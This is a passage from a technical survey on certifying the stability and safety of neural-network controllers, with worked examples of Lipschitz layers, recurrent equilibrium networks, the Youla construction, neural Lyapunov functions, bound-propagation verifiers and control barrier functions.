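where Ψ is a diagonal matrix with positive entries and the matrices A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. For any such matrices and any bias b, the layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

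To see why, compare two inputs and write Δz for the difference between the neurons' outputs. Let s = BᵀΨΔz. Since AAᵀ = I − BBᵀ,

‖Δy‖² = 2‖ΨΔz‖² − 2‖s‖²

The slope restriction on each neuron, weighted by the squared entries of Ψ, gives ‖ΨΔz‖² ≤ √2 sᵀΔh. Therefore

‖Δy‖² ≤ 2√2 sᵀΔh − 2‖s‖² = ‖Δh‖² − ‖Δh − √2 s‖² ≤ ‖Δh‖²

The squared entries of Ψ play the part of LipSDP's multipliers, but training now chooses them along with the weights.

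A and B must still be computed from unconstrained numbers. For one neuron, any real number t gives a valid pair A = (1 − t²)/(1 + t²) and B = 2t/(1 + t²), because their squares add up to 1. The Cayley transform does the same for matrices. An ordinary optimiser can therefore adjust t freely. Multiplying the last layer's output by L sets the Lipschitz bound of the whole network to L.

This construction is less restrictive than limiting the norm of each weight matrix. With A = (1, 1)/√2, B = (1, −1)/√2, both as columns, Ψ = I and ReLU neurons, the layer computes |h| exactly. If both weight matrices were limited to norm at most 1, the same neurons could compute only |h|/2.

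### Recurrent equilibrium networks

A controller with memory needs a guarantee about whole signals. The recurrent equilibrium network (REN) of Revay and colleagues combines a linear system with an implicit layer. With one state q and one neuron, it has the form

q(k+1) = aq(k) + bw(k) + (input terms), w(k) = φ(cq(k) + dw(k) + (input terms))

The output is a linear combination of the state, the neuron's output and the input. It is contracting if it passes the earlier incremental test for two runs with the same inputs:

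(change in V) + 2λΔw(Δv − Δw) < 0

for all differences Δq and Δw that are not both zero, where v is the neuron's input.

The following steps turn arbitrary numbers into a REN that satisfies this condition, here with d = 0:

1. Arrange any nine numbers in a 3 × 3 matrix X and form H = XᵀX + εI with a small ε > 0. H is positive definite for every X.
2. Set e = (h₁₁ + h₃₃)/2 and λ = h₂₂/2.
3. Set a = h₃₁/e, b = h₃₂/e and c = −h₂₁/λ.

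The certificate is V = (e²/h₃₃)Δq². Because e²/h₃₃ is at least 2e − h₃₃ = h₁₁, the left side of the condition is at most

(h₃₁Δq + h₃₂Δw)²/h₃₃ − h₁₁Δq² − 2h₂₁ΔqΔw − h₂₂Δw²

This is minus the smallest value that yᵀHy can take when the first two entries of y are Δq and Δw. It is negative because H is positive definite.

For example, let X have rows (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Ignoring the small ε, H has 2 on its diagonal and 1 everywhere else, so a = b = 0.5 and c = −1. With a tanh neuron and no inputs, the update is q(k+1) = 0.5q(k) − 0.5tanh(q(k)). The slope of this map lies between 0 and 0.5, so any two runs approach each other.

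With more neurons, H has more rows, and part of it sets the weights between neurons. The LMI also ensures that the implicit layer has exactly one solution. For one neuron, the LMI requires d < 1, which is weaker than Calafiore and El Ghaoui's condition |d| < 1. Additional blocks for the input and output give a REN that satisfies a chosen incremental IQC, such as a Lipschitz bound.

Training needs no semidefinite programs, since gradient descent acts on X. Running the network takes more computation, however, because it must solve an implicit equation at every time step. Barbara and colleagues note that this can be slow for large models, and that the construction makes it hard to impose sparse structures such as convolutions. They also cite a proof that contracting RENs can approximate any contracting system with a Lipschitz bound.

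### The Youla construction

A contracting network can still destabilise a plant, so the guarantee has to extend to the closed loop. Barbara and colleagues do this with a construction that Youla and Kučera introduced in the 1970s for linear systems. It combines a base controller that already stabilises the plant with an observer, a model that runs alongside the plant and predicts each measurement. A third component, the Youla parameter Q, receives the difference between the actual and predicted measurements and adds its output to the base controller's. Q may also receive known signals such as the reference. Q can be any contracting network with a Lipschitz bound, and Barbara and colleagues use a REN.

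For example, take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) + w(k), where w is an unknown disturbance, and the base controller −0.7x. If the controller measures x exactly, the observer can predict 1.2x(k) + u(k), and the prediction error is exactly w(k). The loop is

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + Q(w(k−1)) + w(k)

Q's output doesn't affect Q's input, so there is no feedback through Q and its gain can be arbitrarily large. For an ordinary correction that acts on x, the small-gain test only certified Lipschitz constants up to 0.5.

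Stability does not make Q a good controller. With Q(w) = −0.5w, the effect of a single disturbance of 1 disappears after one more step. With Q(w) = 100sin(w), the same disturbance pushes the state to about 85, after which it halves at each step.

The construction relies on an accurate model. If the true coefficient is 1.3 but the observer still uses 1.2, the prediction error contains 0.1x, which Q can influence. The small-gain test then requires Q to have a Lipschitz constant below 4. For a correction that acts directly on x, the limit falls to 0.4.

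Barbara and colleagues prove that the construction is complete for linear plants with partial measurements and for nonlinear plants whose full state the controller measures exactly. In both cases, every suitable Q gives a contracting closed loop with a Lipschitz bound, and every controller that gives such a loop corresponds to some suitable Q. The theorems allow unknown disturbances, but they assume that the base controller already makes the loop contracting and that the observer is contracting and exact when there is no disturbance. The loop must therefore be stable before learning starts, which the projection method does not require.

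### How contraction can be lost

The result fails when the plant is nonlinear, the measurements are partial and unknown disturbances act on the loop. Nonlinearity can then let Q influence its own input even if the model is perfect. Barbara and colleagues give a small example, shown here with the reference at zero:

x(k+1) = 0.5|x(k)| + u(k) + w(k)

The observer, whose state is x̂, runs the same equation without w. Q outputs u = min(2.5 − 5(x − x̂), 0), and the base controller is zero. The next prediction error is 0.5|x| − 0.5|x̂| + w. When x and x̂ have the same sign, half of the old error carries over, keeping its sign if both are positive and switching sign if both are negative. Q's output shifts both states, so it affects the error that Q receives.

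With w held at 2, a run that starts with x = 0 and x̂ = −1 settles at x = −1.44. In a run that starts with x = −1 and x̂ = 0, x eventually cycles through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. The two runs have the same inputs and disturbance but do not converge, so the loop is not contracting.

In this example x is measurable, and the loss comes from an observer that does not use the measurement. If the observer predicted 0.5|x| + u from the measured state, the error would equal w and every run would settle at −3.67. Such an observer is not available when measurements are partial.

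A weaker property survives, which Barbara and colleagues call d-tube contraction. In the example, the prediction error in the next step is at most half the current one plus |w|, whatever Q does. With w = 2 it eventually stays within about 4, which also limits Q's output and the state. In general, the distance between two runs with the same inputs and disturbances satisfies

(distance at step k) ≤ καᵏ + γ·(largest disturbance so far)

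for some α < 1, where κ depends on the starting states. Two runs may remain apart, but only by an amount proportional to the disturbance. Without disturbances they converge. The loop also still responds smoothly to known inputs, so Barbara and colleagues recommend estimating disturbances where possible and passing the estimates to the controller as known inputs.

Limiting Q's gain can recover full contraction. The small-gain test then applies to the loop from Q's output to the prediction error, and filters can allow more gain at some frequencies than at others.

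### Three simulated tests

Barbara and colleagues tested the method on three simulated plants. The first, the only nonlinear one, has three states, two of them measured with noise. The cost penalises only the control input, so it is minimised by doing nothing, which makes the loop unstable. In ten training runs, the Youla controller lowered the cost well below that of the base controller without losing stability. With partial measurements and unknown disturbances, the theory guarantees only the weaker property for this plant.

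The second test used a two-state linear plant whose optimal controller is very close to instability. Each training simulation lasted 100 seconds. The Youla controller came close to the optimal cost, while a REN that acted directly on the measurements never did. Some versions of that REN appeared stable for 100 seconds but diverged in longer simulations. The REN itself was contracting in both cases, so the difference came from how it was connected to the plant.

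In the third test, a cart balances a 10-metre pole with an unknown mass between 0.14 and 0.35 kg. Because the mass is uncertain, Q can influence the prediction error, so Barbara and colleagues limited Q's gain with the filtered small-gain test. For filters of the same shape, their settings allow Q about 230 times as much gain as a correction that acts on the measurements. The Youla controller stayed stable over the whole mass range in simulations eight times as long as those in training. Its cost was close to that of a fixed linear controller designed for the true mass.

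An LSTM, a widely used recurrent network, performed well as a correction to the base controller for most pole masses but became unstable when the pole was light. LSTMs without a base controller sometimes reached a similar cost after many more rounds of training, but even the best of them was unstable in longer simulations.

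## What can be done when no quadratic Lyapunov function fits?

Most of the stability certificates so far use a quadratic Lyapunov function, so the region they certify is an ellipsoid or part of one. The true region of attraction of a nonlinear loop can have a very different shape. For example, the loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)) converges from any start whose magnitude is below a threshold just under 5. Two separate copies of this loop have a square joint region of attraction, and the largest ellipse inside it covers 79 percent of its area. With six copies, the largest ellipsoid covers 8 percent of the region, and with eight, 1.6 percent. The function V(x) = max|xᵢ| fits the region exactly, and a ReLU network can compute it.

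Some stable loops have no quadratic Lyapunov function at all. Take the plant x(k+1) = x(k) + u(k) with the policy u = −3ReLU(x) + 1.4ReLU(−x). The next state is −2x if x is positive and −0.4x if it is negative, so a trajectory from 1 goes to −2, 0.8, −1.6 and 0.64. It shrinks by a fifth every two steps. With one state, every quadratic candidate is a multiple of x², and x² rises from 1 to 4 at the first step. A network with two neurons works:

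V(x) = ReLU(x) + 0.45ReLU(−x)

Along the same trajectory, V takes the values 1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.72 and 0.64.

### Training a network as the Lyapunov function

In larger systems, an optimiser has to find V. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, train it together with the controller. They use the form

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)(x − x*)‖₁

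where φ is a network, x* is the equilibrium, R is a trainable matrix, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. This V is zero at x* and positive elsewhere for any choice of parameters, so training only has to make it decrease.

Like the pendulum study in the previous section, the method alternates between a gradient search for counterexamples and retraining, then runs a verifier at the end. Each round also searches the boundary of the box for the lowest value of V and sets ρ slightly above it. Retraining enlarges the set V(x) < ρ by pulling chosen states into it. It also keeps the weights small, which tends to lower the networks' Lipschitz constants and makes the final proof easier.

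Earlier methods ran a slow exact solver in every round to find the counterexamples. A gradient search is much faster but can miss some. The guarantee remains valid because the verifier still checks every state, but missed counterexamples can shrink the certified region or eliminate it.

Earlier methods also required V to decrease in the whole box, which is impossible if the box contains states from which the loop diverges. When Yang and colleagues imposed this requirement on a simulated quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, the gradient search always found violations. They instead require V to decrease only where V(x) < ρ, and certify the part of that set inside the box.

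This change also lets a quadratic V certify more than an ellipsoid. For the two copies of the one-neuron loop, V = x₁² + x₂² decreases everywhere in the square |xᵢ| ≤ 4, and the loop maps this square into itself. With a large enough ρ, the certified region is the whole square, whereas the earlier methods would certify only the largest disc inside it.

### How a verifier covers a whole box

These experiments use the verifier α,β-CROWN, the subject of the tutorial by Li and colleagues. It tries to prove that F(x) > 0 for every x in a box, where F(x) could be V(x) − V(g(x)). It breaks F into a computation graph of elementary operations, such as additions, products, sines and ReLUs. It then bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions that are valid over the range of inputs the operation can receive.

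For a ReLU whose input y lies between l < 0 and r > 0, the upper bound is the line r(y − l)/(r − l), which joins the two ends of the graph. The lower bound is the line αy, for any α between 0 and 1. If the input cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear on that range and the bounds are exact.

The program works backwards from the output and replaces each operation with one of its lines. It uses the lower line where the operation's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative. The result is a linear function of x that lies below F everywhere in the box, and its minimum over the box is at a corner. This takes about as long as computing a gradient.

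Consider F(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) − x + 0.6 on the interval from 0 to 1. The true minimum is 0.1, at x = 0.5. The neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, so

F(x) ≥ α(2x − 1) − x + 0.6

With α = 0, the right side is 0.6 − x, which falls to −0.4 at x = 1. This bound is too weak to prove the claim, so the program splits the interval at 0.5. On the left half, the neuron outputs zero, and F(x) = 0.6 − x is at least 0.1. On the right half, it outputs 2x − 1, and F(x) = x − 0.4 is also at least 0.1, so the claim holds on the whole interval.

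A better choice of α, such as 0.5, would have made the split unnecessary, because the right side would then equal 0.1 for every x. The program can search for good values of α, which is where the first letter of its name comes from.

Linear bounds also capture how quantities vary together, which the interval calculation of Yin, Seiler and Arcak cannot do. On the same interval, x is at least 0 and ReLU(2x − 1) is at most 1, so intervals alone give a lower bound of only −1 for x − ReLU(2x − 1). The upper line for this neuron is x, so the linear bound on the difference is x − x = 0, which is the exact minimum.

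Because the bounds are differentiable functions of the network's weights, training can also improve them directly. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) does this by penalising pieces of the box where the bound is still negative and splitting the hardest ones during training. Li and colleagues report that a controller trained this way for the planar quadrotor was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone.

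### Near the equilibrium

At the equilibrium, V(x) − V(g(x)) is exactly zero, so even a slightly loose lower bound is negative there. Splitting the region into smaller pieces does not always help. For example, suppose the loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k), with V(x) = x² on the interval from 0 to h. The verifier bounds x² from below by a tangent, 2tx − t², and 0.25x² from above by the line 0.25hx. The tangent minus the line is −t² at x = 0 if t > 0, and −0.25hx if t = 0. Both are negative somewhere in the interval, so no tangent proves that V does not rise, however small h is.

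If V and the loop are piecewise linear, a cut exactly at the equilibrium can solve the problem. In the two-neuron example, V falls by 0.1x for positive x and by 0.05|x| for negative x, and the bounds are exact on either side of zero but not on an interval that contains zero in its interior. A program that starts with the interval from −1 to 2 and always cuts intervals in the middle never cuts at zero. Yang and colleagues therefore changed the splitting rule to favour cuts at the equilibrium.

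Another solution is to allow a small tolerance. In the tutorial's code for a loop with two states, each between −2 and 2, the verifier checks that

V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 10⁻⁶

For the halving loop, the shortfall of 0.25h² drops below this tolerance once h is below 0.002. But the tolerance acts like the disturbance term d in the first section, so the inequality proves only that V eventually falls to about 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. If V(x) = x², the state is then within about 0.003 of the equilibrium. The equilibrium could still be unstable, because a loop whose state grew by 20 percent per step within 0.001 of it would pass the check there.

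For continuous-time loops, Li and colleagues leave out an inner set V(x) < c₁ instead. They prove that every trajectory from the larger certified set enters the inner set in finite time and stays there. In discrete time, a state can jump out of the inner set in a single step, so one has to check separately that it stays. A local proof, such as the sector LMI of Yin and colleagues, could establish convergence to the equilibrium if its certified region contains the inner set.

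### The cost of more dimensions

The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of states. Cutting each side of the box into eight gives 64 pieces with two states, about 260,000 with six and 17 million with eight. A graphics processor can compute bounds for tens of thousands of pieces at once. The program usually cuts a piece along the side where the linear bound varies most and stops splitting it as soon as the bound is conclusive, which avoids a uniform grid.

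The tutorial's control examples have one or two states, but Yang and colleagues report verification times for larger systems. Some of their controllers do not measure the full state and use a neural-network observer to estimate it. The verifier must then search over the state and the estimation error together, which doubles the number of dimensions.

| System | Dimensions searched | Lyapunov function | Verification time |
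| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | network | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | network | 39 seconds |
| Pendulum, only the angle measured | 4 | quadratic | 94 seconds |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | quadratic | 1.1 hours |
| Planar quadrotor with a lidar sensor | 8 | quadratic | 8.9 hours |

The controllers are small, with two to four layers of eight neurons. The box is also small in the eight-dimensional case, where the height can vary by only 0.1 metres either way.

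The quadrotors, the largest systems here, use a quadratic V, so their proofs benefit from exact plant equations and the less restrictive condition on the region, but not from a more flexible function. The largest neural Lyapunov function that Yang and colleagues certified was for the four-dimensional pendulum problem with a stronger motor. They note that quadratic functions are often easier to train.

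Two older kinds of exact solver can check the same inequalities. An SMT solver encodes them as a logical formula over real numbers and searches for a state that violates them. A mixed-integer solver uses a binary variable for each ReLU to record whether it is active, and solves linear problems for different combinations of these variables' values. The mixed-integer approach needs a piecewise linear approximation of the plant.

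According to Yang and colleagues, earlier work with SMT solvers did not get beyond two states, and work with mixed-integer solvers on nonlinear plants reached four. They compared α,β-CROWN with a mixed-integer method on controllers trained by that method's own code:

| System | States | α,β-CROWN | Mixed-integer solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 2 | 11.3 seconds | 7.8 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 11.7 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
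| Cart and pole | 4 | 129 seconds | 448 seconds |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 217 seconds | 1,935 seconds |

Most of the 11.3 seconds for the pendulum is start-up time. The advantage appears only in systems with more states. Some of the developers of α,β-CROWN co-wrote the paper. The last row compares only speed, because a coding error in the mixed-integer method had left out part of the box. Yang and colleagues kept the same smaller region for both programs.

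### Decrease on average over several steps

Instead of looking for a more complicated V, one can ask less of a simple one. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, allow V to rise temporarily. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the states that follow x, they require

(1/M)Σσᵢ V(xᵢ) < V(x)

where the sum runs over the next M steps and the weights σᵢ ≥ 0 average at least 1. At least one of the next M values of V must then be below V(x). Repeating the argument from that state gives a sequence of times, at most M steps apart, at which V keeps falling, and V converges to zero.

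The earlier loop has no quadratic Lyapunov function, but V(x) = x² satisfies this condition with M = 2 and weights 0.1 and 1.9. Starting from x = 1, the next two values of V are 4 and 0.64, and their weighted average is 0.81. Starting from x = −1, the next two values are 0.16 and 0.64, and their weighted average is 0.62.

With a multi-step certificate, the set V(x) ≤ ρ need not be forward invariant. The loop starts in the set x² ≤ 1 and jumps to −2, which would violate a safety constraint of x ≥ −1.5. The certificate proves convergence from the set, but it does not provide the safety guarantee that comes with an ordinary Lyapunov function.

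When the weights are fixed, the condition yields an ordinary Lyapunov function. For two steps with weights that add up to 2, it is W(x) = V(x) + ½σ₂V(g(x)). In the example, W falls from 4.8 to 4.61 at the step from 1 to −2. The appendix of the paper by Long and colleagues gives a different formula, V(x) + βV(g(x)) with β below half the smallest weight. This formula fails in the example, because with β = 0.04 its value rises from 1.16 to 4.03 at the same step. The paper proves its stability theorems separately, without using this formula.

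### Starting from the value function

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already produce a candidate for V, the value function J(x), which estimates the total future cost from state x, with each later step discounted by a further factor γ < 1. It satisfies J(x) = ℓ(x) + γJ(g(x)), where ℓ(x) is the cost of the current step, so J falls at a step only if ℓ(x) > (1 − γ)J(x). With γ = 0.99, J rises whenever it is more than 100 times the current cost.

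Long and colleagues add a correction to J. They first study linear plants with quadratic costs, where the correction is quadratic and an LMI can find it. For the plant x(k+1) = 2x(k) + u(k) with cost x² + u², the optimal controller stabilises the loop exactly when γ > 1/3. At lower values of γ, the controller saves control effort and lets the state grow. An earlier one-step LMI proves stability only for γ above 0.809. The two-step version lowers this bound to 0.623 with weights 1.54 and 0.46, and longer horizons bring it closer to 1/3. With one state, every quadratic candidate for V is a multiple of x² and decreases whenever the loop is stable, so the remaining gap comes from the LMI, not the choice of V.

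For nonlinear plants, one network computes the correction and another sets the weights at each state. Long and colleagues trained both networks on simulated trajectories of policies from three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC. The tasks were to swing up a pole on a cart and a pendulum whose motor supplies at most a fifth of the maximum gravity torque.

| Task | Policies | Steps M | States sampled | States satisfying the condition |
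| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 100 percent |
| Cart and pole | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100 percent |

Long and colleagues left PPO out of the second task because its policy failed to stabilise the cart and pole from some starting states.

The evidence for these policies is a test on samples, not a proof, although the paper describes them as certified. If the samples were independent, then by the 3/n rule the share of violating states is below about 0.03 percent for the pendulum and 0.0003 percent for the cart, with 95 percent confidence. The test also excludes a ball around the equilibrium, of radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart. Even a full proof outside the ball would not show that the state settles at the equilibrium. Long and colleagues acknowledge that verifying such policies together with learned weights is still computationally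 challenging.

They do have proofs for smaller controllers that they trained together with V, using fixed weights and at most three steps. α,β-CROWN verified the condition for the three systems below. The numbers are the volumes of the certified regions:

| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pendulum | 42.9 | 76.7 | 89.6 |
| Vehicle following a path | 21.8 | 23.4 | 23.9 |
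| Planar quadrotor | 103.3 | 109.5 | 113.5 |

The pendulum's region more than doubled, while the other two grew by about a tenth. Verification took longer with more steps because the program has to bound every intermediate state. The pendulum in these proofs has a far stronger motor, with a torque limit about eight times the maximum gravity torque, so it can lift the rod directly. The policies that must swing the rod back and forth to gather momentum passed only the sampled test.

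## How do control barrier functions keep a learned controller out of unsafe states?

Unlike stability, safety requires only a forward invariant set that contains no forbidden states. A control barrier function (CBF) defines such a set and determines, at every state, which control inputs keep the plant inside it. A small optimisation step between the network and the plant can then correct any input that would lead out of the set, so the safety proof does not depend on the network.

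### The barrier condition

Let h be a function of the state that is negative at every unsafe state. In discrete time, h is a CBF if every state x with h(x) ≥ 0 has an allowed input u such that

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

for a fixed γ above 0 and at most 1. The value of h acts as a safety margin, and the condition lets it shrink by at most the fraction γ per step. If the controller chooses such an input at every step, then h after k steps is at least (1 − γ)ᵏ times its starting value. It never becomes negative, so the set h(x) ≥ 0 is forward invariant.

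Most of the literature uses continuous time and plants of the form dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. There the condition, as Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state it, is that some allowed u satisfies

∇h(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where ∇h is the gradient of h, written as a row, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The first term is the rate at which h changes. Deep inside the set, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all.

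The proof is short when α(h) = ah for a constant a > 0. The derivative of e^(at)h is e^(at)(dh/dt + ah), which is never negative, so h at time t is at least e^(−at) times its starting value. A trajectory that starts with h > 0 therefore never reaches the boundary. If it starts on the boundary, the proof also requires ∇h to be nonzero there. Vertovec and colleagues credit the general theorem to a 2017 paper by Ames, Xu, Grizzle and Tabuada.

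### The safety filter

Take the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) and suppose that x must not exceed 1. Let h(x) = 1 − x, and allow h to halve at each step. The condition is

1 − 1.2x − u ≥ 0.5(1 − x)

or u ≤ 0.5 − 0.7x. At x = 0.9, the input must be at most −0.13. If the network proposes u = 0, the state would move to 1.08, so the filter replaces the proposal with −0.13 and the state moves to 0.95. If the network proposes −0.5, the filter leaves it alone. Even a network that always pushes towards the limit can only bring the state closer and closer to 1, because the filtered loop is then x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.5.

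In general, the filter solves this problem at every step: minimise ‖u − π(x)‖² over the allowed inputs u that satisfy the barrier condition. In continuous time the condition is linear in u, however nonlinear f, g and h are. With upper and lower limits on each input, the problem is therefore a quadratic programme, which a computer can solve very quickly. (In discrete time, u appears inside h, and the problem is a quadratic programme only in simpler cases such as the example.)

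Without input limits, there is even a formula for the solution. Let a = ∇h(x)g(x), and let c be the left side of the condition at the network's own proposal. If c ≥ 0, the filter changes nothing. Otherwise it applies

u = π(x) − c·aᵀ/‖a‖²

which meets the condition with equality.

The proof of invariance does not depend on the policy π, so a filter can protect a network that is too large for any of the tests in the earlier sections, and engineers can retrain the network without repeating the proof. However, the filter does not guarantee stability. If the network outputs zero and the example system starts at −1, the state moves to −1.2, then −1.44, and keeps decreasing. The margin h grows at every step, so the filter never intervenes.

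### Input limits

The filter needs a solution at every step, but input limits can mean that none exists. Suppose the actuator in the example can only deliver |u| ≤ 0.15. At x = 1, even the strongest braking gives a next state of 1.2 − 0.15 = 1.05, which is above the safe limit of 1. The largest state the actuator can hold is 0.75, where the growth of 0.2x equals 0.15. So h = 1 − x is not a valid CBF for this plant with this input limit.

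The filter does not fail immediately. At x = 0.9 it still finds a solution, −0.13, which is within the input limit. The next state is 0.95, where it would need −0.165, which exceeds that limit, so the problem has no solution. The trajectory was already certain to become unsafe at x = 0.9, because from any state above 0.75, the distance to 0.75 grows by at least a fifth per step. Even a start at 0.8 crosses the state limit after nine steps of full braking.

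The function h(x) = 0.75 − x is a valid CBF. With u = −0.15, the next value of h is 1.2 times the current one, so whenever h ≥ 0, an allowed input exists that keeps it nonnegative. The new set excludes the safe states between 0.75 and 1, but no controller could have kept the system safe from those states.

A similar problem arises when the input acts on the constrained quantity only indirectly. Let a vehicle have position p and speed v, with dp/dt = v and dv/dt = u, and put a wall at p = 1. The obvious choice h = 1 − p changes at the rate −v, whatever the input is, so a is zero and the filter has no influence. If the vehicle can brake with u = −1, a valid choice is

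h = 1 − p − ½max(v, 0)²

which subtracts the braking distance from the distance to the wall. For v > 0, its rate of change is −v(1 + u), and full braking makes this zero.

Usually, nobody can write down a control barrier function (CBF) by inspection for a plant with four or more states. One benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues is a cart carrying a pole, where the safe set limits only the cart's position and the force is at most 10 newtons. Their CBF is a neural network, which has to learn the information that the braking distance supplied in the earlier example.

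### Errors in the actuator

A valid CBF guarantees safety only for the modelled system. In the earlier example with the limit x ≤ 1 and no input limits, the filter commands −0.2 at x = 1. If the actuator delivers only 90 percent of that command, the next state is 1.2 − 0.18 = 1.02, which is outside the safe set. If the network keeps pushing x upwards, x settles at about 1.05.

A robust CBF requires the barrier condition for every error in a given class. Let the actuator deliver u + q with |q| ≤ 0.1|u|. The worst case is q = 0.1|u|, so the condition becomes

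u + 0.1|u| ≤ 0.5 − 0.7x

At x = 1 the filter now commands −0.222, and 90 percent of that is the required −0.2. However, the filter also intervenes earlier and more strongly. At x = 0.9 it commands −0.144 instead of −0.13, even if the actuator is perfect.

This works because the bound on q holds at each step separately. If the actuator has memory, the bound holds only for sums over time, as an integral quadratic constraint (IQC). In 2021 Seiler, Jankovic and Hellström proposed a way to include such constraints in a continuous-time barrier condition to handle unmodelled dynamics such as actuator lag and delays. A discrete-time version for the example follows.

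Let σ = 0.01u² − q², and suppose that the sum of 2ᵏσ(k) up to every step is non-negative. The filter chooses u such that

h(x(k+1)) − 0.5h(x(k)) ≥ λσ(k)

for every possible q, with a fixed λ > 0. Multiply this inequality by 2ᵏ⁺¹ and add up the first N steps. The terms in h cancel in pairs, which leaves

2ᴺh(x(N)) − h(x(0)) ≥ 2λΣ2ᵏσ(k) ≥ 0

so h never becomes negative. It may shrink by more than half at a single step, when σ is negative, but the losses never accumulate.

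For λ = 20, the worst error is q = 0.025, and the condition on the input becomes

u + 0.2u² + 0.0125 ≤ 0.5 − 0.7x

The filter does not need to measure q. It commands about −0.222 at x = 1, as before, and about −0.147 at x = 0.9. This small extra margin is enough for both the actuator that delivers 90 percent of the command and one that adds 7 percent of the previous command to the current one.

An echo of 10 percent would satisfy the unweighted IQC, but it violates the one with weights 2ᵏ, where each late error counts twice as much as the command that caused it. If h may lose only a tenth of its value per step, the weights grow more slowly and the filter can tolerate an echo of about 9 percent, but it has to slow the approach to the limit much sooner.

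### Training a neural CBF

Sum-of-squares programming, an older way to search for a barrier function, generally works only for polynomial plants and polynomial h. The common benchmark Darboux has only two states and quadratic equations, yet Vertovec and colleagues cite a report that no LMI-based barrier function of degree below six exists for it. With neural networks, there is no need to choose a polynomial form.

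Vertovec and colleagues train the barrier function h on sampled states in two phases. In the first, the loss penalises values of h that are too low at safe samples or too high at unsafe ones, with extra weight on the worst unsafe samples. The second phase gradually adds a penalty for violating the barrier condition, where the violation is computed using the best allowed input.

These aims can conflict. In the example with |u| ≤ 0.15, the states between 0.75 and 1 are safe, so the first penalty pushes h up there, but no h that is positive on those states can satisfy the barrier condition. Training settles on a compromise between the penalties, and only verification can establish whether the resulting h is a CBF.

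### Verifying the gradient

The verifier has to bound the gradient of the network as well as its value. Bound propagation, which the previous section described for values, does not directly extend to gradients. The gradient is a product of weight matrices and activation slopes, and the slopes in every layer vary with the state. Vertovec and colleagues replace each product of two varying quantities with linear bounds. If a is at least 1 and b is at least 3, then (a − 1)(b − 3) ≥ 0, which gives the linear lower bound

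ab ≥ 3a + b − 3

They combine these bounds with linear bounds on the plant's equations, and cover the state space with triangles or their higher-dimensional counterparts. For each piece, the program tries both to prove and to refute the condition. If it can do neither, it splits the piece across its longest edge.

They compared the method with dReal, an SMT solver, on tanh networks for six benchmarks with two to four states. Each row is one benchmark:

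| Neurons per layer | Pieces examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 seconds | 11 minutes |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 seconds | 30 minutes |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 seconds | timeout |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 2.4 minutes | timeout |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 seconds | no result |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 36 minutes | no result |

Where both programs finished, bound propagation was more than 300 times faster, running on an old graphics card with 6 GB of memory. The number of neurons was not the main obstacle, since the largest network took less than three minutes while one with 128 neurons needed three million pieces. The study reports no benchmark on which the method failed, so its results don't show where the method stops working.

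The check covers only a box of states, and it does not require h to be negative on the sides of the box. One benchmark is an aircraft that passes an obstacle at constant speed, with its heading within 90 degrees of straight ahead. The aircraft cannot circle, so it must eventually leave the box, and the proof covers its flight only until it does.

### Kinks in ReLU networks

A ReLU network is linear on each of many polyhedra and has no gradient where they meet. Some earlier verifiers assign the ReLU a slope at its kink by convention. This can go wrong even in one dimension. The network

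h(x) = ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x)

equals −x, so its safe set is x ≤ 0 and its slope is −1 everywhere. If the convention sets the slope of each ReLU at zero to 0, the computed slope of h at the boundary is 0. The plant dx/dt = 1 then passes the test dh/dt ≥ 0 at the boundary, although it drives every state straight out of the safe set.

Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, give an exact condition that needs no such convention. They study a plant with no free input, such as a closed loop whose policy is fixed. A function h that proves safety for such a loop is usually called a barrier certificate, and it only has to satisfy dh/dt ≥ 0 at the boundary.

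On polyhedron i the network equals wᵢᵀx + bᵢ. The safe set is forward invariant if and only if

wᵢᵀf(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary point in each polyhedron that the boundary crosses or shares a face with. Polyhedra that the boundary only touches at an edge or corner do not matter. For example, h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂| describes a diamond. At its corner (1, 0), two polyhedra meet, and their conditions are −f₁ − f₂ ≥ 0 and −f₁ + f₂ ≥ 0. The state must therefore move inwards at least as fast as it moves sideways.

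An earlier exact condition, from 2023, also required checking every combination of polyhedra that meet at the boundary. If ten meet at one point, there are 1,023 combinations to check, compared with at most ten checks here.

Ren and colleagues' program picks one initial state and one unsafe state and bisects the line between them until it finds a piece of the boundary. It then moves along the boundary from polyhedron to polyhedron. In each one, an optimiser searches for a violation of the barrier condition. If it finds none and the system is nonlinear, the solver dReal tries to prove that none exists. Because the condition is exact, a genuine violation proves that the certificate is wrong.

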